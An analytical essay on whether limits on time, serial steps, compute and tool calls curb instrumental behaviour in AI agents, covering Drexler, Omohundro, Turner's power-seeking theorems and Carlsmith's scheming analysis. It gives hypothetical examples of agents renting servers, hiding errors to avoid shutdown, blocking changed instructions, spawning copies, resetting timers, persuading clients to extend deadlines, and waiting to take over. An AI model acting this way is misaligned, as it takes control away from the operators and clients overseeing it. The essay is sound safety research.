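# Wall-clock time, serial steps, compute and action counts as limits on AI tasks

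## Bounded tasks and the behaviours they are meant to prevent

A bounded task is one that an AI system can finish, with a limit on what the system may use to finish it. The limit may apply to time, computation, the number of times the system acts on the outside world, or the money and machinery available to it. For example, translating one sentence within a second is a bounded task, but keeping a company profitable indefinitely is not.

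Engineers set such limits because customers want prompt answers and electricity costs money. AI safety researchers also care about them because they might prevent certain behaviours. An agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, may have reason to gather resources or to keep people from switching it off, because both help with almost any goal. This is called instrumental behaviour. People often claim that a tight enough limit on the task removes the reasons for it, but whether that is true depends on the limit and the behaviour.

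*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, describes a future in which progress in AI yields a growing collection of services, such as translation, driving and the design of neural networks, and does not require a single all-purpose agent with plans of its own. A service typically delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Developing new services is itself a service, so the collection could come to cover nearly every task while each run (one execution of a system, from start to stop) stays small. For example, a developer may use a great deal of computation to build a translation system, but the finished system does not have to include the machinery for building better translators.

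### From a narrow goal to an enormous subgoal

The argument that Drexler sets out to answer begins with a remark that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made to him around 1990. Minsky said that a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess could be served by converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. More hardware lets the machine examine more positions and search deeper, which leads to better moves. However much hardware it has, adding more might still improve its play a little.

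The outcome in this example depends largely on the words "best possible". A request for a decent game would lead to a very different result. So a goal can be narrow in subject and still set no limit on the effort put into it.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) also used chess as an example, warning that a chess-playing robot, unless its designers took special care, would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro (2016) later reduced the reasoning to a set of conditionals in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. If the goal is to play good chess, and a machine that is off plays no chess, then the machine should try to stay on. If more resources would improve its chess, it should get them. He gave conditionals of the same form for resisting changes to its goal, copying itself and improving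 its own algorithms.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, under the name of instrumental convergence. Some subgoals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so a wide range of agents will probably pursue them. As Drexler sets them out, there are five:

- self-preservation, because an agent has to exist in order to pursue a long-term goal;
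- goal-content integrity, because it also has to keep that goal;
- cognitive enhancement, because greater intelligence expands what it can do;
- technological perfection, because better technology does the same;
- resource acquisition, because control of more resources does so too.

Some of the five entries may hold even if others do not. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow used decision theory to test the thesis, supposing that an agent's basic desires are random. He found that a rational agent would still be more likely to choose options that leave less to chance and options that preserve its desires. The second tendency matches Bostrom's goal-content integrity. But these tendencies are much weaker than a prediction that nearly every capable agent will seize what it can, and the details of a task could still matter.

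### Drexler's reply

Drexler accepts the reasoning for agents whose goals have no limit in scope or time. He denies that it applies to most useful work, and his argument depends on several premises, each of which could be false on its own.

The argument starts from the fact that instrumental subgoals are investments. Building a factory or a better version of oneself takes time and energy away from the task, and the return comes later, if enough of the task remains to benefit. Drexler finds this condition in Bostrom's own discussion, which assumes that an agent's final goals concern the future.

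A bounded task, however, ends before the return arrives. Drexler's example is Google's neural translation system, which has no goal beyond translating the sentence it has received. Even if such a system could order a new data centre, the centre would open a year after the translation was finished, too late to affect it.

Drexler concludes from this that pursuing the subgoals would be wasteful, not just pointless. An agent with nothing to gain from extra machines might still collect them if there were no penalty for doing so. If the task penalises every operation, collecting them makes the result worse. Developers can then train and select systems against this waste, including the waste of merely planning to pursue such subgoals. Drexler compares this to the design of racing cars, which can't carry a busload of passengers because the pressure for speed has removed the seats. He requires the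 objective to be bounded in space, time and scope, and to penalise both resource use and side effects. Developers may set the price of computation above its market price if that helps to shape the system.

On this view, greater intelligence makes no difference. Bostrom had argued that a system's intelligence places almost no restriction on what it ultimately wants (the orthogonality thesis), usually to show that a highly intelligent machine might have a terrible goal. Drexler uses the thesis to argue that such a machine can also have a small one. In the talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, given shortly before the report came out, Drexler (2018) imagined a translator that knew all of history, chemistry and human motivation. This knowledge would improve its translations, but it would still be a mathematical function that takes in one string of characters and puts out another.

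The translator may be too easy a case, though. It finishes almost at once and can do nothing except return text, and Drexler himself says that it is not an agent in any conventional sense. A system with no means of acting could not rent a server however long it ran, so the translator cannot show on its own that the bound on the task is what keeps the system harmless. A fairer test would be an agent that spends a week organising a conference, with an email account and a credit card. Drexler does mean his claim to cover agents. In the talk he counted self-driving cars and systems for battlefield tactics among the services that pursue bounded tasks, and for these his claim depends entirely on timing.

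The premises look less secure on timing. In Drexler's summary of Bostrom's list, only self-preservation and goal-content integrity depend on a long-term goal. The other three expand what an agent can do, sometimes within minutes. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that a superintelligent AI would prefer fast plans to slow ones, other things being equal, because a fast plan leaves fewer chances for something to go wrong. The agent therefore has some control over how long a subgoal takes to become useful, and whether acquiring resources helps within a given task depends on how fast the agent can acquire them.

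A task with an end gives an agent no reason to preserve itself afterwards, but it does give the agent a reason to keep running until the task ends. Omohundro's sentence about staying on applies to a single game of chess as well as to a career of chess, because a machine that loses power at move twenty does not finish the game. Drexler's reply shortens the period in which an agent has reason to avoid shutdown but does not eliminate it.

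Drexler (2025) also argues, in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, that the fear of such behaviour comes from intuitions shaped by evolution, because every intelligence people have known evolved. The 2019 report lists assumptions that follow from this, such as the assumption that an AI system exists continuously, when in practice operators start one on demand. This argument does not answer Omohundro's case, which never relied on evolution and which he also applies to committees, companies and anything else that is trying to accomplish something. The point about duration does answer it. "Play good chess" is an activity with no set end, and the conditionals apply much less to an agent that has one game to play and no stake in the next.

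Even where the reply works, it applies only to individual tasks. Drexler grants that human organisations, or AI agents that employ AI services, might pursue the subgoals that no single service has reason to pursue. A firm could become rich and hard to dislodge by running ten thousand bounded tasks a day. He also thinks that competition makes an economy as a whole drift towards acquiring resources and better technology, without any agent planning it.

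### The quantities behind the word "bounded"

Drexler's phrase combines bounds on results, resources and time, and elsewhere he adds space and scope. *Task goal*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, also combines several bounds. It describes a goal that an agent can fully achieve in bounded space and time with limited effort. Its example is an enchanted broomstick told to fill a cauldron. If the instruction is to make the cauldron at least 90 per cent full with at least 95 per cent probability, all plans that reach those figures score equally, and further effort does not raise the score.

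That bound on the result largely fixes the problem in Minsky's example. A machine whose goal is to beat a given opponent with 95 per cent probability does not need the rest of the planet once it reaches that figure. But the same entry notes that the broomstick could fill the cauldron as instructed and then destroy the world after one o'clock, because the instruction does not forbid other effects. A process inside the system might also pursue an unlimited aim of its own while the system as a whole met its modest target.

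Limits on different resources also differ in which behaviours they discourage. Suppose an agent has one hour to search for a flaw in a large program. If it can rent a hundred more computers in two minutes, the time limit does little to discourage it from doing so, because it can use them for the remaining fifty-eight minutes. Under a limit on total computation across all machines, the extra computers could finish the permitted work sooner but could not do more of it. A limit of five outgoing messages would let the agent compute for the full hour but might stop it from renting anything. Drexler's reply can be right about one of these limits and wrong about another, and each limit needs its own exact measure before anyone can tell.

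Limits on wall-clock time, serial steps, compute and action counts all restrict the work an agent does. They don't determine what the agent cares about, which is central to much of the disagreement. *If Anyone Builds It* derives its conclusions from open-ended preferences that no amount of resources would satisfy. Limiting a system with such preferences to an hour's run does not make its goals end with the hour.

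### Six behaviours to check against a limit

Because the limits differ, we should test them against each instrumental behaviour separately. Five of these behaviours come from Omohundro's sentences about chess, and a sixth arises only when there is a limit. The examples below all concern an agent that has one afternoon and one server to translate a technical manual.

- Gaining resources means bringing money, machines, energy or access under the agent's control beyond what it had at the start. The agent charges four more servers to the client's account.
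- Avoiding shutdown means acting so that people cannot stop the run, or do not think of stopping it, before the agent is done. The agent conceals an error that would have led the operator to halt the job.
- Protecting one's goals means preventing others from changing what the agent is trying to achieve. When the client decides that a summary would do, the agent blocks the new instruction and carries on with the full translation.
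- Improving one's own abilities means changing one's program, training or tools so as to perform better. The agent retrains itself on a collection of engineering texts before it starts.
- Making copies or successors means starting further instances (running copies of the same system) or setting up another system to pursue the same goal. The agent launches ten instances, one for each chapter, or leaves behind a program that will resume the work tomorrow.
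- Removing the limit means altering the limit, the way of measuring it or the mechanism that enforces it. The agent sets back the clock that times its run, or talks the client into another week.

Bostrom's cognitive enhancement falls under improving one's abilities, as does technological perfection when the technology is the agent's own equipment. Copies have their own entry because they serve more than one purpose. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives (2013)* describes them mainly as protection, because a system that spreads copies of itself, or of proxy agents with the same aims, across many places loses little when one fails. Ten copies can also work on ten chapters at once, which matters a great deal when the limit is on time.

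Some behaviours on the list can be acceptable, as when a client has asked for ten instances. The concern is an agent that does these things unasked because they help. A limit can counter this by removing the reason (nothing is left to gain before the task ends) or the means (no messages remain with which to rent a server). A small task does not automatically remove either. *Task AGI*, another Alignment Forum entry, argues that a general AI with limited tasks would not automatically refrain from improving itself, though its designers could in principle hold its power to the level the tasks require.

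Neither Bostrom's five subgoals nor Omohundro's conditionals include removing the limit, but removing it matters for Drexler's argument, which depends on the task ending before investments become useful. If an AI can get another week by sending the client one persuasive message, it becomes worthwhile to order a new server that takes three days to arrive.

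## Four ways to measure how much a task may use

Developers can limit a run by clock time, but they also limit runs by the number of tokens a model may write or the number of times it may use a tool. An agent under a token or tool-use limit may finish in two minutes or still be running in three days, so those limits alone don't determine whether a three-day delivery will arrive before the task ends.

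An agent built on a language model works in turns. In each turn the model writes some text, one token (a word or part of a word) after another. The text may include a tool call, which is a request to run a program, search the web or send an email. Software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation, and the next turn begins. For an agent of this kind, four quantities cover most of the limits that developers set:

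- Wall-clock time, W, is the time that passes in the outside world between the start and end of a run. The unit is the second.
- Serial steps, S, also called depth, are the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. The unit is the token or the turn.
- Total compute, C, is all the computation used, summed over every instance. The unit is the operation (a single addition or multiplication, for example) or the token.
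- Action count, A, is the number of times the system affects something outside itself. The unit is the tool call.

### What each unit counts

Wall-clock time includes the time an agent spends waiting, but some software can also limit working time, which does not. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's program for testing AI systems, has both a time limit and a "working limit", which excludes time spent waiting, for example, for a connection to the model or for a person to answer a question. A run can therefore last much longer than its working limit, and UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, part of the Inspect documentation, tells developers always to set a time limit as well. One of its examples combines ten minutes of working time with thirty minutes of clock time. Only clock time determines whether a delivery can arrive before the task ends, because the delivery keeps moving while the agent is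 idle.

Docker's *Budget*, a page of instructions for its agent tool, describes a time limit that adds up the durations of the agents' turns. Ten agents working in parallel for one minute would therefore use ten minutes of the limit. This makes it closer to a limit on total compute than to a wall-clock limit.

Serial steps are harder to count. Each token a model writes depends on the tokens before it, so a thousand tokens written in one conversation form a chain a thousand steps long. Reading adds much less to the chain because a model can process a whole page of input at once. Turns are a coarser unit, since one turn may contain ten tokens or ten thousand.

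A turn limit also does not always measure the longest chain. In Inspect, each turn counts towards every turn limit in force at the time, so the turns of subagents (agents given parts of a task by a main agent) add up. Ten subagents working in parallel for thirty turns each use three hundred turns, but their longest chain is thirty. The two numbers are the same when a single instance does all the work.

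Developers often measure total compute by counting tokens, because operations are harder to observe. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, note that the compute an agent uses roughly corresponds to the number of tokens it generates while reasoning, for a given model and hardware. A larger model usually performs more operations per token, so ten million tokens from a large model usually take more compute than ten million from a small one.

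A token limit also depends on which tokens count. By default, Inspect counts both the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. Developers can choose to count only the tokens written, or to use a formula such as a tenth of the tokens read plus all the tokens written. The choice makes a large difference in long conversations, because the model rereads the earlier conversation at every turn.

Suppose that on each turn an agent rereads everything it has written so far and then writes 2,000 more tokens. After 99 turns it has written 198,000 tokens and read about 9.7 million. A limit of 10 million on all tokens would stop it about here, while a limit of 10 million on written tokens would let it continue for 5,000 turns. Many agents shorten their history as they go, which narrows the gap. The examples below count only written tokens.

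Whatever the unit, a limit on total compute has to cover all instances together. If each subagent had its own allowance, a run could use N times the cap by starting N subagents. This is why agents that share a named budget in Docker all draw on a single amount.

Actions are the easiest to count if each tool call is treated as one action. But a single call may send one email or start a program that sends thousands, so a limit on actions needs a rule about what counts as an action.

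### Converting an hour into steps, compute and actions

These four quantities are related through p, the number of instances running at once; v, the number of steps each instance takes per second; and c, the number of operations in each step.

Each step in a chain has to wait for the one before it, so a chain cannot grow faster than v steps a second, however many instances are running. Over a run of W seconds this gives

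S ≤ vW

The instances can all work at the same time, though. Together they take at most pvW steps, and each step costs c operations, so

C ≤ cpvW

Actions need one more rate. If an instance writes at least k tokens for every tool call, then

A ≤ pvW/k

All three formulas give upper limits, because an instance may sit idle while it waits for a tool or a reply.

Under a one-hour limit, an instance that writes 100 tokens a second can write 360,000 tokens. Since it writes them one after another, the longest possible chain of serial steps is also 360,000. At one tool call per 2,000 tokens, it can act 180 times.

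If the hardware becomes ten times faster, the same hour allows 3.6 million tokens, still in one chain, and 1,800 tool calls. The agent can therefore follow a line of reasoning ten times as long.

If the speed stays at 100 tokens a second but a thousand instances run together, they can write 360 million tokens and make 180,000 tool calls in the hour. But no chain can be longer than 360,000 tokens. Passing a result from one instance to another halfway through doesn't help, because the second can't begin its part until the first has finished. So the thousand instances can try a thousand approaches to a problem, but they can't follow any of them further than a single instance could.

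The number of instances often changes during a run. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well language models manage groups of subagents, averages the number of active subagents, weighting each number by how long it lasted. The same kind of average, taken over the whole run, can replace p in the formulas for C and A. For example, if one instance works alone for 54 minutes and a thousand work together for the other six, the average is about 101 instances, although a check at a random moment would probably find only one at work. The run can produce about 36 million tokens, nearly all of them in those six minutes.

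### Converting a token cap into time

Suppose instead that the limit is 10 million tokens in total, with no limit on time. One instance writing 100 tokens a second takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to use them. If the work divides perfectly, a thousand instances can write 10,000 tokens each and finish in 100 seconds. At one tool call per 2,000 tokens, both approaches take 5,000 actions.

The 28-hour figure is close to the length of a real agent's run. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a test in which its coding agent built a design tool from an empty folder. The agent ran for about 25 hours without interruption and used about 13 million tokens, an average of roughly 144 a second. OpenAI does not say whether the total includes tokens the model read, so the agent may have written far fewer than 144 a second.

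The 100-second figure depends much more on the task. Computer scientists studied the same problem for ordinary processors long before language models, and their main result applies here with little change. *Lecture 2 Notes* (Westrick, 2025), from a New York University course, represents a computation as a set of steps connected by arrows, where an arrow means one step must wait for another. The total number of steps is the "work", and the number of steps on the longest path along the arrows is the "span", which is the same as serial steps.

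Let N be the total number of steps, so that C = cN. (Westrick writes W for work, but W already stands for wall-clock time here.) If T(p) is the time that p processors need, measured in steps, then the work-span law is

T(p) ≥ max(N/p, S)

This is because each processor still has N/p steps to do even if the processors share the work perfectly, and because no number of processors can get through the longest chain faster than one step at a time. Dividing these step counts by v converts them to seconds and gives W ≥ N/(pv) and W ≥ S/v. These are the earlier formulas for C and S rearranged, so the work-span law and the conversions from an hour express the same facts.

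The law gives a minimum time. A maximum comes from Brent (1974), in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, who proved that p processors can always finish within

T(p) ≤ S + (N − S)/p

To prove this, suppose that with unlimited processors the computation takes S rounds, each doing some number of steps at once. With only p processors, a round of s steps takes s/p rounds, rounded up to a whole number, and the rounding adds at most 1 − 1/p. The S original rounds therefore take at most N/p + S(1 − 1/p) rounds in total, which is Brent's bound written another way.

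Westrick gives the slightly looser bound N/p + S and notes that a very simple method achieves it, which is to never leave a processor idle while a step is ready. Since N/p + S is at most twice the larger of its two terms, this method never takes more than twice the best possible time. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit of extra instances without a clever schedule, and so can an agent that starts extra instances of itself.

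Suppose the longest chain in the 10 million tokens is 100,000 tokens that have to be written in order. A thousand instances still write only 10,000 tokens each on average, but the chain takes 100,000 steps, or 1,000 seconds. Brent's upper bound for the whole job is 109,900 steps, or 1,099 seconds. The job therefore takes between about 17 and 18 minutes, at least ten times the 100 seconds that a perfectly divisible job would take, although the chain is only one per cent of the work.

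Westrick calls the ratio N/S the parallelism of a computation. It is the greatest speedup that any number of processors can give, and in this example it is 100. Going from one instance to a hundred could save more than a day, but going from a thousand to a million would save less than two minutes.

### How well agents divide their work

*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this ratio for agents that research difficult questions on the web. A main agent can give parts of a question to several subagents, which search at the same time and report back. The paper counted each tool call as a step. The total was the number of calls made by all the agents, and the longest chain was the main agent's calls plus those of the slowest subagent in each group.

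Suppose the main agent makes 20 calls, and its three subagents make 10, 15 and 40. The total is 85 calls and the longest chain is 60, so the speedup is about 1.4. A fourth subagent would shorten the chain only if it took over some of the work of the subagent that makes 40 calls.

The measured speedups were similarly small, ranging from 1.39 to 1.71 across five systems tested on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. Even in the best case, the longest chain was more than half as long as all the work done in sequence. These speedups are far below the thousandfold speedup in the example of perfect division. But they depend on how these agents split their work, and a better manager might split the same questions further. Other tasks, such as checking ten thousand files for the same error, are much easier to divide.

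Wu and colleagues also warn that their ratio is not a speedup in wall-clock time, because it leaves out communication between agents, competition for shared machines and differences in how long tools take. Brent's proof also leaves out the time needed to fetch data and communicate between processors.

For language models, this overhead can be large. *SquidAgent* (2026) reports that parallel systems often fall short of the expected speedup and can be slower than a single agent. One cause is that each parallel worker has to rediscover the same conventions and earlier decisions, which a single agent has to learn only once. This uses up tokens as well as time. If each of the thousand instances spends 5,000 tokens working out what the project is about, together they use half of a shared cap of 10 million tokens, whereas a single instance would use only 5,000.

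So extra instances weaken a time limit less than the formula for C implies, because that formula counts wasted tokens along with useful ones. They can still weaken it a great deal when the task has many independent parts.

### When a limit in one measure limits another

A one-hour limit caps the longest chain of serial steps only if speed stays fixed. It caps total compute only if speed, the number of instances and the compute used per step all stay fixed. For either of these caps to limit the number of actions too, the number of tokens per tool call must also stay fixed.

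The table starts from one instance that generates 100 tokens a second and makes one tool call per 2,000 tokens, then changes one thing at a time. The compute cap is a fixed number of operations, enough for 10 million tokens at the original number of operations per token. The times assume that the work divides perfectly among instances and that none is ever idle.

| Change | Longest chain in one hour | Total tokens in one hour | Tool calls in one hour | Time to use up the compute cap | Tool calls under the compute cap |
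|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360,000 | 360,000 | 180 | 28 hours | 5,000 |
| Hardware ten times faster | 3.6 million | 3.6 million | 1,800 | 2.8 hours | 5,000 |
| A thousand instances | 360,000 | 360 million | 180,000 | 100 seconds | 5,000 |
| Twice the operations per token, at the same speed | 360,000 | 360,000, using twice the compute | 180 | 14 hours | 2,500 |
| One tool call per 1,000 tokens | 360,000 | 360,000 | 360 | 28 hours | 10,000 |

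The last row is probably more realistic than the first for web research. Multiplying the average chain lengths Wu and colleagues report by the average speedups gives a rough total number of tool calls. By that estimate, their systems used about 800 to 1,000 tokens per call, so 10 million tokens would allow 10,000 calls or more. Their token counts may also include text the models read, in which case the models wrote even fewer tokens per call.

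Some conversions work in only one direction. A cap on total compute also caps the longest chain, whatever the speed or number of instances, because a chain cannot contain more steps than the whole run. But it does not set a deadline. An agent could write half of its 10 million tokens today, wait a month for a delivery, and write the rest afterwards. A limit on serial steps does not limit total compute, since any number of separate chains can stay under it. A limit on tool calls does not limit how long the agent thinks between them.

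All four measures also count what a system uses rather than what it achieves. Wu and colleagues trained an agent to delegate better, without rewarding it for taking fewer steps. Its average longest chain on BrowseComp fell from about 403 tool calls to 244, while its accuracy rose from 72.5 to 73.5 per cent. A limit of 300 calls in a chain would have cut short many more runs before the training than after it. If a developer sets a limit for one version of a model, the next version may be able to do considerably more within it.

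The conversions are least reliable when an agent has reason to change the quantities they depend on. It can run more instances by renting servers or launching copies, and run faster by moving to better chips. It might also reduce the compute each step uses by rewriting its own program. These are instrumental behaviours, which the limit was supposed to prevent. The agent translating the manual could launch its ten instances, finish within its afternoon and still use ten times the compute its client expected. The client can treat the afternoon as a limit on compute only if something else prevents the agent from launching extra instances.

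## A limit on the run and a limit on what the agent cares about

When a client gives an agent one afternoon to translate a manual, the deadline determines when the run stops but not what the agent wants. One agent might want the best possible score for the pages it hands in by the deadline, while another might want the manual to sell well next year. They therefore have reasons to spend the afternoon differently.

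"Time-bounded" can mean two things. An imposed limit is a point at which software or a person ends the run. A horizon is how far into the future the agent's goals extend. An agent with a horizon of six o'clock gives no weight to anything that happens after six, whether or not anyone ends the run.

The difference is easy to write down for reinforcement learning, a method of training in which a system learns to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. An agent with a horizon of H steps chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of

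r(1) + r(2) + … + r(H)

where r(t) is the reward at step t. An imposed limit of L steps does not change this sum. It only ends the agent's activity at step L. If H is larger than L, the agent still cares about rewards that arrive after it has stopped.

Drexler's reply to the fear of instrumental behaviour works only if the system cares only about the near future. A translation system that cared about every future translation would still want the data centre in his example, which opens a year later, even if its own run lasted one second.

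### Four combinations

A run may or may not have an imposed stop, and the agent may have a long or a short horizon. An agent that runs a company indefinitely and cares about its profits over the coming decades has no stop and a long horizon, so all the usual instrumental reasoning applies to it.

Even if the operator plans to stop this agent at six o'clock, the agent still cares about the next few decades, so the stop is an obstacle to its goal. It has reason to keep running past six or, failing that, to leave behind something that will continue its work.

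An agent can also have a short horizon even if nothing limits how long it runs. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) defines an agent that acts for an infinite number of steps but plans only N steps ahead. Its horizon moves forward as it acts, so it always cares about the next N steps. It never starts an investment that takes more than N steps to pay off. Mistakes in how its reward function values the far future are also less dangerous. According to the paper, people could exploit the agent's short-sightedness if they ever had to fight it.

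An agent that makes only short plans can still accumulate resources over a long run. If a rented server pays for itself within an hour, an agent with a one-hour horizon has a reason to rent another every hour, and after a month it may have hundreds. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that short-sighted agents are more likely to give up a form of power once they have finished with it. That seems plausible for servers, which cost money to keep, but it is less reassuring for passwords, which are free to keep.

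The fourth agent has an imposed stop and a horizon that ends at or before that stop. Drexler's argument describes this agent. The table shows which of the six behaviours an agent still has reason to carry out under each combination. It does not show whether the agent has the means to do so.

| Behaviour | No stop, long horizon | Stop, long horizon | No stop, short horizon | Stop, horizon no later than the stop |
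|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining resources | Worthwhile | Worthwhile if they help before the stop, or if a successor can use them | Worthwhile if they help within the horizon | Worthwhile if they help within the horizon |
| Avoiding shutdown | Worthwhile | Worthwhile, both before the deadline and at it | Worthwhile at every step, for the sake of the next N | Worthwhile until the horizon |
| Protecting one's goals | Worthwhile | Worthwhile, especially if a successor will act on them | Worthwhile against changes that matter within the horizon | Worthwhile against changes that matter within the horizon |
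| Improving one's abilities | Worthwhile | Worthwhile if the gain comes before the stop, or if a successor inherits it | Worthwhile if the gain comes within the horizon | Worthwhile if the gain comes within the horizon |
| Making copies or successors | Worthwhile | Worthwhile, since a successor can continue after the stop | Worthwhile if they help within the horizon | Copies that help within the horizon are worthwhile, but later successors are not |
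| Removing the limit | No time limit to remove | Worthwhile | No time limit to remove | Usually not worthwhile |

The last cell includes "usually" because the answer depends on whether the horizon is a fixed time or the end of the run. An agent that cares about outcomes only until six o'clock gains nothing by running until seven. But an agent that wants as much reward as it can collect before its run ends gets more from a longer run, because its horizon moves with the stop. It has a reason to extend the limit even though it cares about nothing after its own run. To remove that reason, a designer has to fix the horizon separately from the stop.

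### Waiting six months for a takeover

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives a clear case in which a short horizon would help. It compares an AI system that performs well in training in order to gain power later with one that performs equally well but wants only the reward from its current episode, meaning the period whose results training directly rewards or punishes.

Suppose no AI system can take over, or seize control of its own reward, for at least six months. If the second system's episode is shorter than that, it has no reason to attempt or help with a takeover. It may even have a reason to expose other AI systems' takeover plans, if it learns of them and can earn reward by telling people. The first system has reason to start preparing immediately.

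The six months here are the wait before a takeover becomes possible. A takeover that could start today but took six months would give the same result, provided that all its benefits came at the end. If the takeover instead gave the system control of its reward after a week, a month-long episode would be long enough for the system to benefit.

Carlsmith also warns that the more people rely on a limited horizon for safety, the more they need to ensure that it holds. Long episodes provide less protection, and developers who want AI systems to do long tasks may well train them on long episodes. Even a short episode can produce a long-lasting goal. If a system cares about the number stored in a database as its reward, and someone might later edit that number, the system has a reason to guard the database indefinitely, even if the task took only five minutes.

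Training may also fail to produce the time horizon developers intended. In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers reward a system for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. A system that wants as many coins as possible over all time might score the same as one that cares only about coins collected in those ten minutes. Developers could offer the system a choice between coins now and more coins later, and penalise it for choosing later. But a system that understands how its training works might choose the coins now to keep its long-term goal.

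An experiment by Krueger and colleagues (2020), which Carlsmith describes, shows that the word "episode" can mislead. Each day, an agent could take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If each day is a separate episode, the agent should take the point, and agents trained with policy gradients, a common method, learned to do so. Another method, Q-learning, estimates how much reward each action brings. In one set of results, two of five Q-learning agents learned to give the points away almost 90 per cent of the time, even though the algorithm ignored reward from future days. These agents tended to give points away on days after they had already done so, so their estimates attributed the 10 points they received from the previous day to the current day's giving.

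### Days or steps

Carlsmith defines an episode in calendar time, but he notes that a model may have little use for calendar time during training. It might instead develop a sense of how many tokens, clicks or steps in a simulated world it has left. These counts can differ from calendar time because training can pause and restart, and a user may wait a day before replying. He thinks this mismatch makes goals that outlast the episode more likely, because a goal has to end at some point in calendar time to stay within the episode.

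Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so an instance that wrote 100 tokens a second without pausing would write about 1.6 billion tokens. If its horizon were 1.6 billion tokens rather than six months, that horizon would cover only 18 days on hardware ten times faster. If the instance ran for just one hour a day at the original speed, the same horizon would cover 12 years, which is long enough to wait for a takeover that becomes possible in six months.

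Days are the right unit for Carlsmith's case because his six months describe when something becomes possible in the outside world. Steps may still affect that date. Faster hardware could bring it forward if the main obstacle to a takeover is the amount of planning it needs, but faster planning might make little difference if the obstacle is a factory that nobody has built yet.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* raises the further problem that an AI system might find ways to stop and start its internal clock. Suppose an agent measures its horizon in its own steps and orders a server that takes three days to arrive. If it can suspend itself until then, the wait uses up none of its horizon. It could wait for Drexler's data centre in the same way. An imposed limit has the same weakness if it relies on a clock the agent can stop. Operators can fix this by timing the run on another machine,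 but the agent would still measure its horizon in its own steps.

### Power-seeking when the future is barely discounted

In the best-known theorems about power-seeking, time is measured in steps. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that move between a finite number of states and receive a reward in each one. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, so distant rewards count for less but there is no sharp horizon. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is a rough measure of how many steps ahead the agent looks. This is 100 steps at γ = 0.99, while at γ = 0 the agent considers only the next state.

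The paper defines the power of a state s by averaging over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the greatest discounted reward that the agent can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent could not affect. The factor in front keeps the result on the same scale when γ changes. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in the better one, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

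The argument about power-seeking is based on symmetry. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any one of 100 states, one of which is shutdown. If we shuffle the rewards among the states, shutdown gets the highest reward in only 1% of the arrangements. In the other 99%, an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future has to avoid shutdown.

Turner and colleagues prove shutdown avoidance for this kind of agent, which corresponds to γ = 1. Such an agent gives no weight to the first afternoon, because one afternoon does not affect an average over an endless future. They conjecture that when γ is slightly below 1, optimal agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

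The tendency can disappear when the horizon is very short. Suppose one path leads to many options and another to few, but each starts with a single next state. An agent with γ = 0 compares only those two states, so if rewards are random, each path is equally likely to be best. But Turner and colleagues prove that, at any γ strictly between 0 and 1, more reward functions favour one path over another if it offers an exact copy of the other's options plus some useful extra ones. They acknowledge that few environments have the symmetry this requires.

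These results are about optimal agents, and every arrangement of the rewards is weighted equally. Developers do not choose rewards at random, so the fraction of arrangements that favour avoiding shutdown is not the probability that a real system will avoid it.

If the operator ends every run at step L whatever the agent does, every path leads to the same final state and has the same average reward, so the symmetry argument gives the agent no reason to prefer any path. But if even one path lets the agent get past the stop and settle somewhere else, the stop is like any other shutdown, and most arrangements of the rewards favour avoiding it.

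### Horizons and influence over people

An agent that cannot alter its timer may still be able to persuade the person who controls the timer. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask when an AI system has an incentive to change what people want. They identify three ways the length of the horizon matters.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing someone's mind takes twenty conversations, a system trained to look ten conversations ahead cannot carry out the whole plan during training, so it cannot learn that the plan works.

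Influence also becomes more worthwhile as the horizon grows. In one of the paper's examples, a system can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob dislikes the first piece of conspiracy content, so the system loses 100 points. After that he wants more, and the system gains 100 points for each further piece. It breaks even at the second step, so influencing Bob yields a net gain only if the system looks at least three steps ahead. The paper proves a general version for a class of simple cases in which the influence is permanent. If the user's changed preferences allow a higher average reward than the original ones, influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough.

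The third effect favours longer horizons, because clickbait wins a click now but makes people trust the recommendations less later. A system with a horizon of one step always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can predict the overall loss. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

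For the agent translating the manual, the first two effects make a short horizon look safer. Talking the client into another week takes time away from the translation, and an agent that cares about nothing after six o'clock has no use for the week. The third effect makes a short horizon look less safe. If the agent can hide a mistake until six, it has no reason to care that the client will find it tomorrow and never trust the agent again. An agent that plans further ahead might behave better that afternoon simply because it wants to keep the client's trust.

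### An agent in a locked room

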